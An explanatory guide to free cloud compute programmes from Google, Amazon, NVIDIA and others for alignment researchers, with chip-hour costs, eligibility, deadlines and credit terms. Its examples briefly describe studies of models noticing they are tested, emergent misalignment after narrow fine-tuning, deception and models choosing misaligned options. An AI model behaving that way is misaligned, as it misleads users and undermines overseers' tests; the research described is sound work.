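# Free cloud compute for alignment research: Google's TPU Research Cloud and vendor research credits

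## What free vendor compute is and which alignment experiments need it

Free vendor compute is computing power that a cloud company lets outside researchers use without charge. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all made such offers, mostly to researchers in any field who work with large amounts of data or with AI models. Alignment researchers can use such offers too. They study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how those systems fail to. How useful an offer is to them depends on the experiment. Some studies need one chip for two days, a few need a hundred chips for more than a week, and some need no chips.

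### Chips and chip-hours

These chips are accelerators, designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. A language model stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, called parameters, and produces text by multiplying those tables with numbers that represent the input. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands. The most common accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which was "originally designed for manipulating computer graphics", according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, for neural networks from the start. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads a number from memory once and passes it through a grid of thousands of arithmetic units, which avoids repeated memory reads. Amazon's equivalent is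 Trainium.

Memory matters as much as speed. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes before any computation starts. Nvidia's H200 GPU holds 141 gigabytes, the older H100 holds 80, and Google's Trillium chip, also sold as TPU v6e, holds 32. Running a 70-billion-parameter model therefore requires one H200, two H100s or at least five linked Trillium chips.

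A chip-hour is one accelerator used for one hour (a GPU-hour if the chip is a GPU). When Google put Trillium on sale in Europe, heise online's *KI-Chips* gave the price in the Amsterdam data centre as $2.97 per chip-hour, without a long-term commitment. heise online puts a Trillium chip at 918 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) and the previous v5e chip at 197, so chip-hours on different chips are not interchangeable, and a count of them gives little more than the order of magnitude of an experiment.

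### Credit and quota

One of the two forms of vendor help is a credit, a sum set against a cloud bill. As of July 2026, a student can request up to $5,000 of research credit from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, which would buy nearly 1,700 chip-hours at about $3 each. The credit lasts one year, and AWS bills the account for any usage the credit doesn't cover.

Quota is permission to use up to a stated number of chips of one type in one place, and ordinary customers still pay for every hour they use. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU quotas* lists a default of 512 Trillium cores per project in each zone, plus 1,536 as preemptible (spot) capacity, meaning spare machines that Google can take back at any time. Google's programme for researchers, the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), provides quota without the TPU charge. The programme's *FAQ* stated in July 2026 that Google grants the quota temporarily to an accepted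 applicant's cloud project, and that the applicant still pays for storage and for the small ordinary machines that drive the TPUs.

A reply to the user wok1909 on Google's developer forum mentions up to 50 TPU v4 chips for one month through TRC. Running all 50 continuously for 30 days would give 36,000 chip-hours, but few projects will get that much, because quota limits how many chips a project can use without reserving any. Google Cloud's *Manage queued resources* says that even on-demand quota, the kind that Google does not interrupt, "doesn't guarantee there will be enough available Cloud TPU resources". A month's quota also loses value every day the code isn't ready, whereas a researcher with a credit can debug for two months and still have most of the money.

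### Why vendors give compute away

Google announced its programme on 17 May 2017 in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017), which offered a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs for open research. Each device had up to 180 teraflops of computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory. The programme was first named after TensorFlow, Google's library for writing neural network code. Applicants did not have to belong to a university, and Stone especially encouraged people "with non-traditional backgrounds". Companies with proprietary projects had a separate programme. Google later changed the name, and members of the old programme automatically became members of the new one, according to an archived copy of its *TPU Research Cloud* page. In August 2026 the current version of that page still advertised "more than 1,000" devices. The whole 2017 cluster had a peak performance of 180 petaflops,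 and a single pod of 256 Trillium chips now reaches about 235.

In its 2017 announcement, Google asked researchers to publish their results and give "concrete, constructive feedback" on the programme and the TPU platform in return for free compute. Both conditions were still in place in 2026. Outside researchers run unusual code, and Google learns from their complaints where its chips and software fall short.

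Vendors also offer free compute to attract customers. Alexandre Laterre, who leads research at the AI company InstaDeep, writes in Google's *Researcher Spotlight* that InstaDeep joined TRC in 2022 and that the program "quickly became our primary infrastructure for all our research". Google picked this testimonial, so it is better evidence of what Google hopes for than of what usually happens. Still, a team whose code already runs on TPUs has a good reason to rent them when the free period ends. AWS's credit terms of December 2024 describe credit as merely "a means to provide an incentive to use our Services".

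A third motive is to get outside researchers' help with software, because a new chip sells badly if the libraries they rely on don't run well on it. Amazon has committed $110 million to Build on Trainium, a programme that gives university teams compute hours to develop model architectures, libraries and performance improvements for its Trainium chip, with the results released as open source. AWS welcomes proposals that use popular open-source libraries and contribute back to them. The trade publication CIO Dive described the programme as promoting use of Amazon's chip, and EMARKETER's *Amazon’s $110 million AI push* raised the concern that AWS decides who receives the grants and may be serving its own strategy as much as science. A proposal to measure how often a model deceives its users therefore looks stronger if it also produces a working library for recording a model's internal states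 on Trainium, since the measurement alone offers Amazon little of what it asked for.

### Four kinds of experiment

The demand for chips differs by a factor of several hundred between one alignment study and another.

| Kind of experiment | Rough scale, 2025–2026 | Free compute that could serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | No chip-hours; $2,600 to $200,000 in fees | Credit, if it covers the model |
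| Reading a model's internals | 40 to 1,000 chip-hours per study | Credit or quota |
| Fine-tuning a model | Under 1 to 35 chip-hours per run; 250 to 1,000 per study | Credit or quota; linked chips for the largest models |
| Training from scratch | About 20,000 chip-hours for a model of 6.9 billion parameters; fewer for smaller ones | Large quota over weeks, or a supercomputer allocation |

**Querying a closed model.** The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private, sells access through a programming interface (API), and charges by the amount of text sent and received. The researcher's computer only sends requests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models notice they are being tested, cost $2,627 to replicate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models act on without mentioning them, cost $5,043 across seven models. The experiments in *Improving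 Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $200,000. In these experiments, one model plays the auditor and holds a long test conversation with the model under study, while other models give feedback and judge how realistic the test looks, so each audit incurs charges for several models.

Free TPUs don't help with this kind of work, and Google doesn't allow TRC quota to be used on Vertex, its managed AI platform. A credit can help if the vendor's cloud sells the model and the credit's terms include that service. By amount alone, the largest AWS student credit would cover the first of these studies, fall $43 short of the second and pay for a fortieth of the third.

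**Reading a model's internals.** The researcher runs text through an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and records the intermediate numbers, called activations. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between a test and real use. They subtracted the average activations on examples of real use from the average on test-like examples, and used the resulting direction as a detector, or probe. They built 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets. The best scored 0.829 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The experiments took about 40 GPU-hours in total on one H200.

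Experiments need more compute when the researcher changes activations as well as recording them, or trains extra networks to interpret them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used about 250 GPU-hours on six models, including preliminary runs, and spent most of the time per model testing about 98,000 ways of steering its output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, small networks that learn to imitate one layer of a model in a form that people can read more easily. Training one transcoder took about three hours on an H200, but the training sweeps and evaluations listed in the paper add up to roughly 900 to 1,000 H200-hours. The probe study *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) cost about $7,000 in rented compute.

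This work suits free compute best because it divides into short jobs on one or two chips, and a researcher who saves the activations to disk loses little when the vendor takes a machine back. Storage is cheap too, at less than $10 a month for the 414 gigabytes of data in the high-stakes study.

**Fine-tuning a model to show a chosen fault.** Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. Alignment researchers use it to create a fault on purpose, so that they can study how it arises and test remedies. One much-studied fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested defences against it on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.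 They estimate that 100 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model take 80 GPU-hours, or less than an hour per run. The whole study took about 1,000 GPU-hours, excluding preliminary experiments, because they tried each defence at several strengths on four datasets and then tested every resulting model.

The training method affects compute use far more than the dataset does. *AVCORP* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect deception. Supervised tuning, where the model imitates given answers, took 20 to 24 minutes on one H100. Reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones, took 25 to 34 hours because it generated 32 answers at each of 450 steps. A run that long is likely to be interrupted on spot capacity, so it needs checkpoints, which are saved copies from which it can resume.

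Researchers disagree about whether small models are good enough for this research, and the answer determines what kind of grant to request. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed emergent misalignment consistently, and the effect was concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. But Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to about 25% of general questions after training on bad legal examples, and to 4% after training on insecure code. The choice of dataset seems to explain some of the conflict, so a researcher with a small grant can reasonably start with a small model and a dataset that produces the effect in it. The parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model alone fill 13 Trillium chips, so a grant for work on models that large must include chips with fast links between them.

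Free chips also don't cover the cost of the closed models that many of these studies use to grade answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its main judge, and the transcoder comparison made 50,000 to 80,000 judging calls to Claude.

**Training from scratch.** Some experiments study what a model learns in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they had read about AI. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios. The model that also read synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of its training text, chose it in 9%. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, equivalent to a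 hundred H100s running for more than eight days, and the team did not have enough compute to repeat runs with different random seeds. They trained the models on Isambard, a British public supercomputer.

Training smaller models on less text takes less compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) and models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so, going by the runs of Tice and colleagues, a model of the smaller size should need about a twentieth of the 20,000 hours and one of the larger size about two-fifths. Adding the new text to a finished model would also save compute. Tice and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as spreading the text throughout training. After the usual later training, their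 models chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time with late text and 13.2% with the text spread throughout. The late version needed one billion extra tokens, against 550 billion for the full run. But Minder and colleagues' models behaved better in moral dilemmas when the added text, short reflections on values, was there from the start, and the advantage over late insertion grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger. The two teams added different kinds of text and used different tests, so neither result refutes the other. A project with only enough compute for the late version may miss an effect that a full run would show.

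A $5,000 student credit would buy less than a tenth of the hours needed for a 6.9-billion-parameter run. By the rough estimate above, fifty v4 chips for a month might be enough to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model several times over, and perhaps one with 3 billion parameters, if the chips were available most of the time, though the v4 is older and slower than the H100. That grant would not be enough for a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Teams that work at this scale tend to combine sources. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining text, used GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave to develop its filters and compute from Isambard to test whether the safeguards survived tampering.

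## Finding a programme that is open and that accepts you

By December 2026 the largest free offers to researchers had closed or had no visible way to apply. The offers most likely to still be open are modest cloud credits from Google and Amazon. Both go to people at universities, and Google's may also go to staff of nonprofit research institutes. Researchers with no such employer have far fewer options, because Google had closed the application form for its TPU Research Cloud by the end of May.

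Lists of grants on university websites are a poor guide to what is open. Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* still described a quarterly application cycle after NVIDIA had stopped taking proposals. In August 2026 UBC ARC's *Google Cloud Platform*, a page for researchers at the University of British Columbia, listed up to $5,000 in Google credit for PhD students, five times Google's own limit for them. Companies are also slow to update their own pages, so an applicant should open the application form before writing a proposal.

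### Whether the TPU Research Cloud still takes applicants

TRC is the natural first choice because Google has asked little of applicants. In November 2024 its application form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, required only a name, email address, organisation, job title and country, with no research proposal or budget. Participants in Google's Researcher Spotlight include Arya Girish Manjaramkar, a tenth-grade student in Canada whose team adapted a six-billion-parameter model to write code; Sayak Paul, a machine learning engineer who joined in 2019 and used the chips to reproduce published papers; and Yang Song, a Stanford PhD student who listed AI safety among the applications of the research. In the 2017 announcement, Stone welcomed repeat applications for different projects.

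By 30 May 2026 Google had closed this form to new responses, with a standard notice that gives no reason or reopening date. On 27 August the programme's main page had no "Apply now" button, though an older copy from Google had two. Google also used to invite researchers to "apply for access" to the cluster, but now writes only that the programme lets them access it. The new wording is weaker evidence than the closed form, because Google may have changed the page long before it closed the form. The older copy mentions only v2 and v3 chips, the second and third generations of TPU, so it is probably several years old.

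There is also some evidence that the programme is still running, but it doesn't show that Google admitted anyone new after May. In its FAQ of 10 July 2026, Google invited anyone to sign up through the main page and promised invitations on a rolling basis, but it may not have updated the FAQ. A step-by-step guide, awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, last checked on 11 June 2026, addresses readers who have "just received" free quota, but it would be just as useful to someone Google approved before the form closed.

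Google most likely stopped accepting new people through the public form but kept serving those already admitted. It may also have moved applications to another route that the main page doesn't show. Google was still advertising the programme in late August, so it is too early to conclude that it has closed for good.

A shortage of chips could explain a pause. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* summarised a Bloomberg report that Google's AI researchers, including teams at Google DeepMind, were competing for computing resources that the company also sells to Anthropic and Meta. If Google's own staff have to compete for compute, free use by outsiders is an obvious thing to cut. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and Google could reopen the form at any time.

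As of December 2026, researchers interested in TRC should ask its team directly whether it is admitting people. The awesomeskills.dev guide recommends using the programme's support email address or its dedicated channel on Google's developer Discord server. Earlier participants have a stronger case because they can point to published results and ask for quota for a new project. Nobody should plan a project around TRC until Google replies.

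Applicants should have a working cloud billing account before Google approves them, because Google grants the quota within minutes of acceptance and, according to the awesomeskills.dev guide, it usually lasts 30 days. In *Student researcher blocked*, Rafy, an undergraduate in Bangladesh studying the internals of Google's open-weight model Gemma-2, described receiving quota for v5e and v6e chips but being unable to start them. Google would not verify Rafy's billing account without an international credit card. Rafy had applied for a Google research credit on 8 April and expected to wait four to six weeks while the quota went unused.

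That credit would probably not have helped. Google requires applicants to have a billing account first, and the credit is for faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, not undergraduates. A more promising route is for a university or a collaborator to link the project to an account that Google has already verified. The remaining charges are small, and according to awesomeskills.dev, new Google Cloud accounts come with $300 of free credit that can go towards them.

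### Google's credits, awards and free notebooks

Anyone can use a TPU for free, without applying or setting up a machine, through notebooks in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. Google was still advertising this in August 2026, but it does not promise TRC applicants any particular number of hours there. The notebooks are most useful for checking that code runs on a TPU before a 30-day quota starts. A researcher can also use them to record the activations of a small model.

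The main standing offer is the Google Cloud research credit. Under Google's *Application guidelines* as of April 2026, faculty members and postdoctoral researchers can receive one award of up to $5,000. PhD students can receive up to $1,000 and may apply again each year, and master's students are not eligible. Google accepts applications all year and generally decides within six to eight weeks. Applicants submit a research proposal and a cost estimate from Google's pricing calculator, and only one person may apply per proposal. Faculty who have used up their award can get another by referring two colleagues who qualify.

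At the Trillium price of about $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys about 335 chip-hours, which is eight times what Nguyen and colleagues needed for their probes and a third of what Kaczér and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The full $5,000 would cover the fine-tuning study with some room for failed runs. Google tells applicants that the credit is seed funding and "not designed to fully fund research", so a proposal for a pilot with a definite result fits the programme better than a request to support a whole research agenda.

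It is less certain that nonprofit staff still qualify. In May 2024 Google accepted researchers at nonprofit research institutions whose mission was to expand academic research and advance open scientific knowledge for society's benefit. It refused for-profit institutions, so an alignment group set up as a company would not have qualified. In April 2024 the limit for researchers at nonprofit labs was $5,000. Google's 2026 documents mention only academics. The April 2026 guidelines open the programme to "academic researchers", and a March 2026 copy of Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* describes the credit as being for faculty researchers and PhD candidates. Google may have dropped nonprofits or may just have had its usual applicants in mind, so it would be safer for a nonprofit to ask before applying. Google also restricted the 2024 programme to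 listed countries and offered researchers elsewhere a form to register their interest.

Google's largest offer in 2026 was its awards for research and teaching with TPUs. According to MIKE Lab's *Unlock Funding and Compute for Your ML Research!*, a research group's notice to its members, winners would receive an unrestricted gift of $25,000 to $100,000, time on the latest TPUs, cloud credits and help from Google engineers. Faculty at any degree-granting university could apply with a proposal of one or two pages, as could PhD students who named a faculty supervisor. Google reviewed applications as they came in and stopped accepting them on 30 June 2026.

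The themes were foundational machine learning, applied science and open-source tools for TPU users, and did not include alignment. The open-source theme would have suited some alignment work, since Google named MaxText, its library for training language models in JAX, as an example of a tool it wanted extended. A tool that records a model's activations during MaxText training could have fit. If Google repeats the awards in 2027, a team with such a tool half-finished by spring will be well placed. Google's *Application Companion* limited the 2026 round of its other academic awards, open from 26 June to 7 August, to quantum computing, so that round offered alignment researchers nothing.

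Some universities also distribute larger Google credits themselves. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), for example, offers Stanford researchers up to $100,000 through its *Google Cloud Credit Grants*. Students can apply with a faculty mentor's endorsement. Applications require one paragraph for requests up to $5,000, one page for up to $20,000 and two pages for larger amounts. The institute favours small and medium requests and warns that demand has made the grants competitive. The 2026 call closed on 16 September. Researchers at other universities can ask their computing office about local schemes, which rarely appear in general lists of grants.

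### Amazon's research credits and Trainium awards

Amazon's standing offer is AWS Cloud Credit for Research. In July 2026, AWS listed full-time faculty, full-time research staff and graduate students at accredited research institutions as eligible. Students can receive up to $5,000, and AWS sets no upper limit for faculty and staff. The student offer is five times Google's for a PhD student, and it includes master's students, whom Google excludes.

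AWS usually takes 90 to 120 days to decide and refuses to speed up reviews. A student who applies to both programmes on 5 December 2026 would normally hear from Google in the second half of January 2027 and from AWS between 5 March and 4 April. The AWS credit would therefore arrive too late for a conference deadline in February, but it could pay for the follow-up experiments.

Applicants also have to present their work in the programme's terms. AWS supports researchers who build public software or tools, test whether a research workload or open dataset is worth moving to the cloud, or train a community to use the cloud. A plan to "study deception in language models" matches none of these aims as written. The same project could qualify if the researcher promised to publish its test suite as a tool for others to run, or to compare the cost of recording activations on AWS machines and on a university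 cluster. Either promise would commit the researcher to extra work without changing the science much.

Build on Trainium is much larger and harder to enter. AWS's *Build on Trainium* describes a dedicated cluster of up to 40,000 first-generation Trainium chips in Trn1 machines. Participating teams reserve blocks of capacity, which suits long training runs better than spot machines do. Researchers get in by winning an Amazon Research Award under the Build on Trainium topic, which provides Trainium credit and access to the cluster.

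The spring 2026 round offered awards of $50,000 to $80,000 and closed on 6 May, according to University at Albany's *Amazon Science*. Amazon pays the money as an unrestricted gift to the lead researcher's "academic institution or organization" and keeps no rights to the results. The budget may not include indirect costs, the share that a university normally takes for overheads. Amazon runs several rounds, so a December applicant may find a current call on its research website.

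The six university projects that AWS presents show what it likes to support. A group at Carnegie Mellon improved FlashAttention, a fast method for one of the main calculations in a language model, in about a week. Researchers at Berkeley and Illinois also work on software that runs models efficiently. The other three projects have more applied subjects. A lab at MIT used 32 Trainium machines for more than 180 experiments on medical ultrasound, and a team at UCLA simulated quantum circuits. The project closest to AI safety is at the University of Technology Sydney, which works on watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-made images. Amazon evidently accepts applied subjects when the research makes serious use of the chip, which leaves room for alignment experiments that need large training runs. In the spring round Amazon also offered a topic on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks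 with little supervision. A study of how such systems misbehave would fit that topic more naturally, and applicants would not have to promise a Trainium library.

### NVIDIA, Microsoft and credit for querying models

NVIDIA's academic grants were the largest source of free GPU time that any of these vendors publicised, but NVIDIA closed them in the summer of 2026. Its *Call for Proposals* of March 2026 offered each winner up to 30,000 H100 GPU-hours, to be used within six months on at most eight GPUs at once. One of Tice and colleagues' 20,000-hour training runs would have taken 104 days on eight GPUs. The grant could have covered one such run and part of a second, but not the comparison between several models that was the purpose of their study.

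NVIDIA accepted proposals only from full-time faculty at universities that award research doctorates, so postdoctoral researchers and students had to apply through an eligible faculty member. Projects that used an AI model had to use NVIDIA's models wherever possible. The subjects included benchmarks that expose the failures of language models. A year earlier, "Generative AI Alignment and Inference" was one of three areas of interest, according to Sorbonne University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* (2025). NVIDIA took proposals for that round until 30 September and expected to announce its decisions in December, according to Sorbonne University's *Submit Your Academic Grant Program Proposal*.

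At 9:50 on the morning of 30 June, the posted deadline, ivorysj found NVIDIA's academic grant portal already shut (*Academic research grant portal closed early?*). An NVIDIA employee replied on the company's forum that the programme had "shut down early", and on 21 August NVIDIA's *Academic Grant Program* was still "currently not accepting new applications". NVIDIA pointed the applicant to hardware discounts and graduate fellowships, neither of which gives a team time on a cluster. The early closure is a good reason to submit any proposal well before its deadline.

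Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme named alignment as a goal and gave researchers up to $20,000 in credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That programme has ended, and its successor concerns agentic AI. Alignment researchers who study agents may qualify for it, but they should count on Azure credit only once they have found a call with a current deadline.

Small cloud companies sometimes have looser rules than large ones. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out GPUs, opened a support programme in January 2026 for "academic and independent researchers" whose work needs a lot of GPU time, and reported early interest by late February. Small companies can change or end these programmes quickly, so applicants should ask how many hours they would get and for how long.

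For experiments that only query a closed model, the best source of credit is often the model's developer. In 2025 OpenAI offered researchers up to $1,000 in credit for its models, and Anthropic offered credit for Claude to people working on AI safety and alignment. $1,000 would pay for a little over a third of a replication of *EvalDetectBench*. Both offers may have changed since.

### Status at the latest check

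The table gives the most recent dated evidence for each programme. Only programmes with a standing application process are likely to be open in December without a new call.

| Programme | Who may apply | Award | Time to a decision | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Colab TPUs | Anyone | Free use in a browser, amount not guaranteed | None | Open, 27 August 2026 |
| TPU Research Cloud | Anyone | TPU quota, usually for 30 days | Not stated | Form closed by 30 May 2026; FAQ still invited sign-ups on 10 July |
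| Google Cloud research credits | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students; nonprofit research staff under the 2024 rules | Up to $5,000, or $1,000 a year for PhD students | 6 to 8 weeks | Open, April 2026 |
| Google TPU awards | Faculty; PhD students with a supervisor | $25,000 to $100,000 plus TPU time | Not stated | Closed 30 June 2026 |
| AWS Cloud Credit for Research | Full-time faculty and research staff, graduate students | Up to $5,000 for students, no limit for staff | 90 to 120 days | Open, 15 July 2026 |
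| Build on Trainium, through Amazon Research Awards | Mainly university teams | $50,000 to $80,000 plus Trainium credit | Not stated | Spring round closed 6 May 2026 |
| NVIDIA academic grants | Full-time faculty | Up to 30,000 H100-hours | About 2 to 3 months in 2025 | Closed, 21 August 2026 |
| Microsoft, Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Academic researchers | Up to $20,000 in Azure credit | No longer applies | Ended |
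| Yotta Labs research support | Academic and independent researchers | GPU time, amount not stated | Not stated | Running, 26 February 2026 |

### What three applicants could get in December 2026

An unaffiliated researcher who wants to train probes on an open-weight model can start on Colab the same day, and should also write to the TRC team and Yotta Labs, though none of these guarantees more than small experiments. Google's and Amazon's research credits both require an institution, and TRC, the one large programme that did not, has closed its application form. But they may not need a grant for a first study. At $3 an hour, the GPU time for Nguyen and colleagues' probes would cost around $120. Renting a GPU for a week is quicker than applying for any grant, and the results would strengthen a later application.

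A university collaborator who really takes part in the project would help this researcher most. A faculty member could apply for up to $5,000 in credit from Google, or a larger sum from AWS, and bring the researcher into the project. Google's terms require faculty to accept the credit on behalf of their institution, use it for the project described in the application and not transfer it. The professor therefore has to run the account and take responsibility for the work, and the researcher should settle in advance who controls the data and who may publish.

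A fiscal sponsor would help much less. This is an established charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal form of its own. A general-purpose charity is neither an accredited research institution, as AWS requires, nor a nonprofit research institution of the kind Google described in 2024. A sponsor is mainly useful for receiving cash from funders such as the Alignment Project, and the researcher can then use that money to rent chips.

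A PhD student is in the best position of the three. In December the student can apply to Google for $1,000 and to AWS for $5,000, with a separate plan for each so that the credits pay for different parts of the project. It makes sense to run a pilot on Google's credit in February and the main experiments on AWS from April. At $3 an hour, the two credits would buy about 2,000 chip-hours, twice what Kaczér and colleagues used. If the pilot depends on TPUs, the student can adapt the code on Colab while waiting. Of the two, only AWS is open to a master's student.

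As a faculty member, the supervisor can ask Google for up to $5,000 in credits under a separate proposal, ask AWS for an amount with no fixed limit, and lead an application to Amazon's next Trainium round. The student should also ask whether the university distributes its own credits, as Stanford does. Of the vendor programmes described here, only a Trainium award might be enough in December 2026 for a pretraining experiment on the scale of Tice and colleagues' study, if Amazon has a round open.

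A small nonprofit that does alignment research falls between the other two. If Google still accepts nonprofits, the group's best chance is the Google research credit, worth up to $5,000. Google has a precedent for this. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud research credits expand to nonprofits* quotes the engineering director of AI2, a nonprofit AI institute, on using Google's cloud for extra capacity before deadlines. AI2 is large and well known, though. A group of four people should show that it publishes its results and code openly, because Google made open scientific knowledge a condition. In 2024 Google described the $5,000 as an award to a researcher, so two staff members with different projects could each apply.

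AWS will probably refuse the nonprofit a research credit, since few small groups are accredited research institutions. General credits for charities are easier to get but much smaller. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft was giving eligible organisations $5,000 a year in Azure credit and AWS was giving charities $1,000, but the article is several years old, so the amounts need checking. A fiscal sponsor with charitable status could help a new group claim these credits before it is registered itself, if the vendor lets the sponsor pass them on. For anything bigger, the nonprofit needs a university partner, ideally one where a faculty member already works on the project and can lead the application. Amazon's research awards may be an exception, because they can go to an "organization" as well as a university. A nonprofit with a strong Trainium or agent project should ask Amazon whether it qualifies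 before looking for a partner.

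## Reading the terms before accepting

A project may be unable to use its full award, because the vendor's terms set when the award expires and which machines it can pay for. Some clauses also limit what a researcher may publish or make a model write. A few rule out common safety experiments. Others don't make clear whether an experiment is allowed, and then the researcher needs a written answer from the vendor before the first run.

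### When the award ends

Under terms last updated in December 2024, AWS research credit expires one year after the researcher receives the code or the credit reaches the account, whichever comes first. Waiting to redeem the code until the experiment is ready therefore doesn't delay its expiry. In its answers for recipients, AWS counts the year from the day the credit reaches the account, but it is safer to plan by the earlier date. The credit can't pay bills from earlier months, but it covers the whole billing month in which it expires, so credit that expires on 10 April still pays for a machine used on 28 April.

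AWS does not extend credits automatically. A researcher who has unspent credit, or who spent it too fast, can submit a new competitive application for the same project and report what they achieved with the first award.

Under the March 2026 copy of Google's terms, a Google Cloud research credit lasts 365 days from redemption, although an older Google FAQ counts from the day of issue. The recipient must activate the credit within 60 days of the start date given in the application. The credit doesn't cover work already done. Google has told applicants that a project can win only one award, so a project that lets its credit lapse can't get another.

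A late start can leave part of an award unspent when it expires. Suppose a student wins $5,000 from AWS and plans to spend it evenly over twelve months, at about $417 a month. If the code takes four months longer than expected, the student spends $3,333 in the remaining eight months and the other $1,667, a third of the award, expires. Spending all of it in eight months would take $625 a month, one and a half times the planned rate, which is easy with many short jobs but hard if each run depends on the results of the last. With the same four-month delay, a recipient who redeems a Google credit 60 days after the planned start loses only about two months of spending, or a sixth, and one who gave a later start date in the application may lose nothing.

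TRC quota expires much sooner. Google's FAQ did not give a length as of July 2026, but a tutorial by Coma and awesomeskills.dev both say 30 days. At that length, ten days spent installing software use up a third of the quota period, the same share as four months of a one-year credit. Google can grant quota again, but not always as much. In the forum post *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining*, a user who had joined TRC for the third time in two years could barely get one interruptible v3 device, after previously running five that Google did not interrupt.

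### What the credit will pay for

AWS credit works only on eligible services. According to AWS's *Allowed services*, recipients see the list after they redeem the credit, and AWS will not add to it later, so applicants should name every service they need in the proposal. This matters most for work on closed models, which AWS sells through its Bedrock service. Didier, answering a question about Bedrock in *Applying for AWS Cloud Credits for Research*, concluded that any service can qualify if the proposal explains the need. But AWS excludes purchases through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, unless it authorises them, so an applicant who wants to query Claude should ask whether the credit covers that model. AWS also excludes Mechanical Turk, where researchers hire people for small tasks such as rating a model's answers.

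For rented machines, AWS limits research credit to on-demand machines (rented by the hour without commitment) and spot machines. It also excludes upfront fees, such as those for long-term discount plans. Losing those discounts hardly matters to a project that lasts a few months. The exclusion is a larger problem for Capacity Blocks, which reserve scarce chips for a fixed period, because AWS charges for them up front.

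As of September 2026, AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* let customers reserve up to 64 machines in one block, up to eight weeks before the start date. Options included H100 and Trainium machines. Customers pay the full price when they reserve, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, and cannot cancel. AWS does not list Capacity Blocks among its exclusions, but the ban on upfront fees and the limit to on-demand and spot machines both seem to rule them out. AWS can authorise exceptions to the ban on upfront fees, so an applicant who needs reserved chips should ask for one in the proposal.

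Without a reservation, the credit holder competes with paying customers for whatever machines are available. According to an answer in the forum thread *Unable to create On-Demand Capacity Reservation for instance type p4de.24xlarge*, capacity for such specialised GPU machines "can be limited" and changes with demand. A probe study can wait a day for its one GPU, but a pretraining run needs many machines at once, and a large credit doesn't guarantee them.

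AWS encourages researchers to use spot machines, which cost up to 90% less than on-demand ones, and to request less credit accordingly. But 90% is the maximum discount, and an applicant who budgets for it could run out of credit halfway through the study. A safer budget uses the current spot price for the chip and adds time to redo interrupted work.

AWS also doesn't let recipients combine credit with its other promotional offers without its permission, so a student whose group holds a Trainium award should ask before using both on one project. Google's list of exclusions is shorter. In its older FAQ, Google ruled out only its Maps products, support packages and cryptocurrency mining.

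### When the credit runs out or the vendor withdraws it

AWS requires a valid payment card to redeem credit. When the credit expires or runs out, the machines keep running and AWS charges the card, with no refunds. At $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip machine left on from 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday costs about $1,500. AWS also charges the card for ineligible services while credit remains, and the credit does not cover sales taxes.

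AWS recommends billing alerts, but these only send a warning, so a researcher should also set each machine to shut down when its job ends. If a university pays for several AWS accounts with one bill, AWS applies the credit to the whole bill, so other groups can use it up, and the researcher can't get it back. AWS therefore recommends keeping the credit in an account that is billed separately.

When Google's teaching credit runs out, Google stops the machines and deletes stored data after 30 days. The teaching credit needs no billing details, but the research credit does, so a researcher should assume that Google will charge the registered payment method once the research credit runs out.

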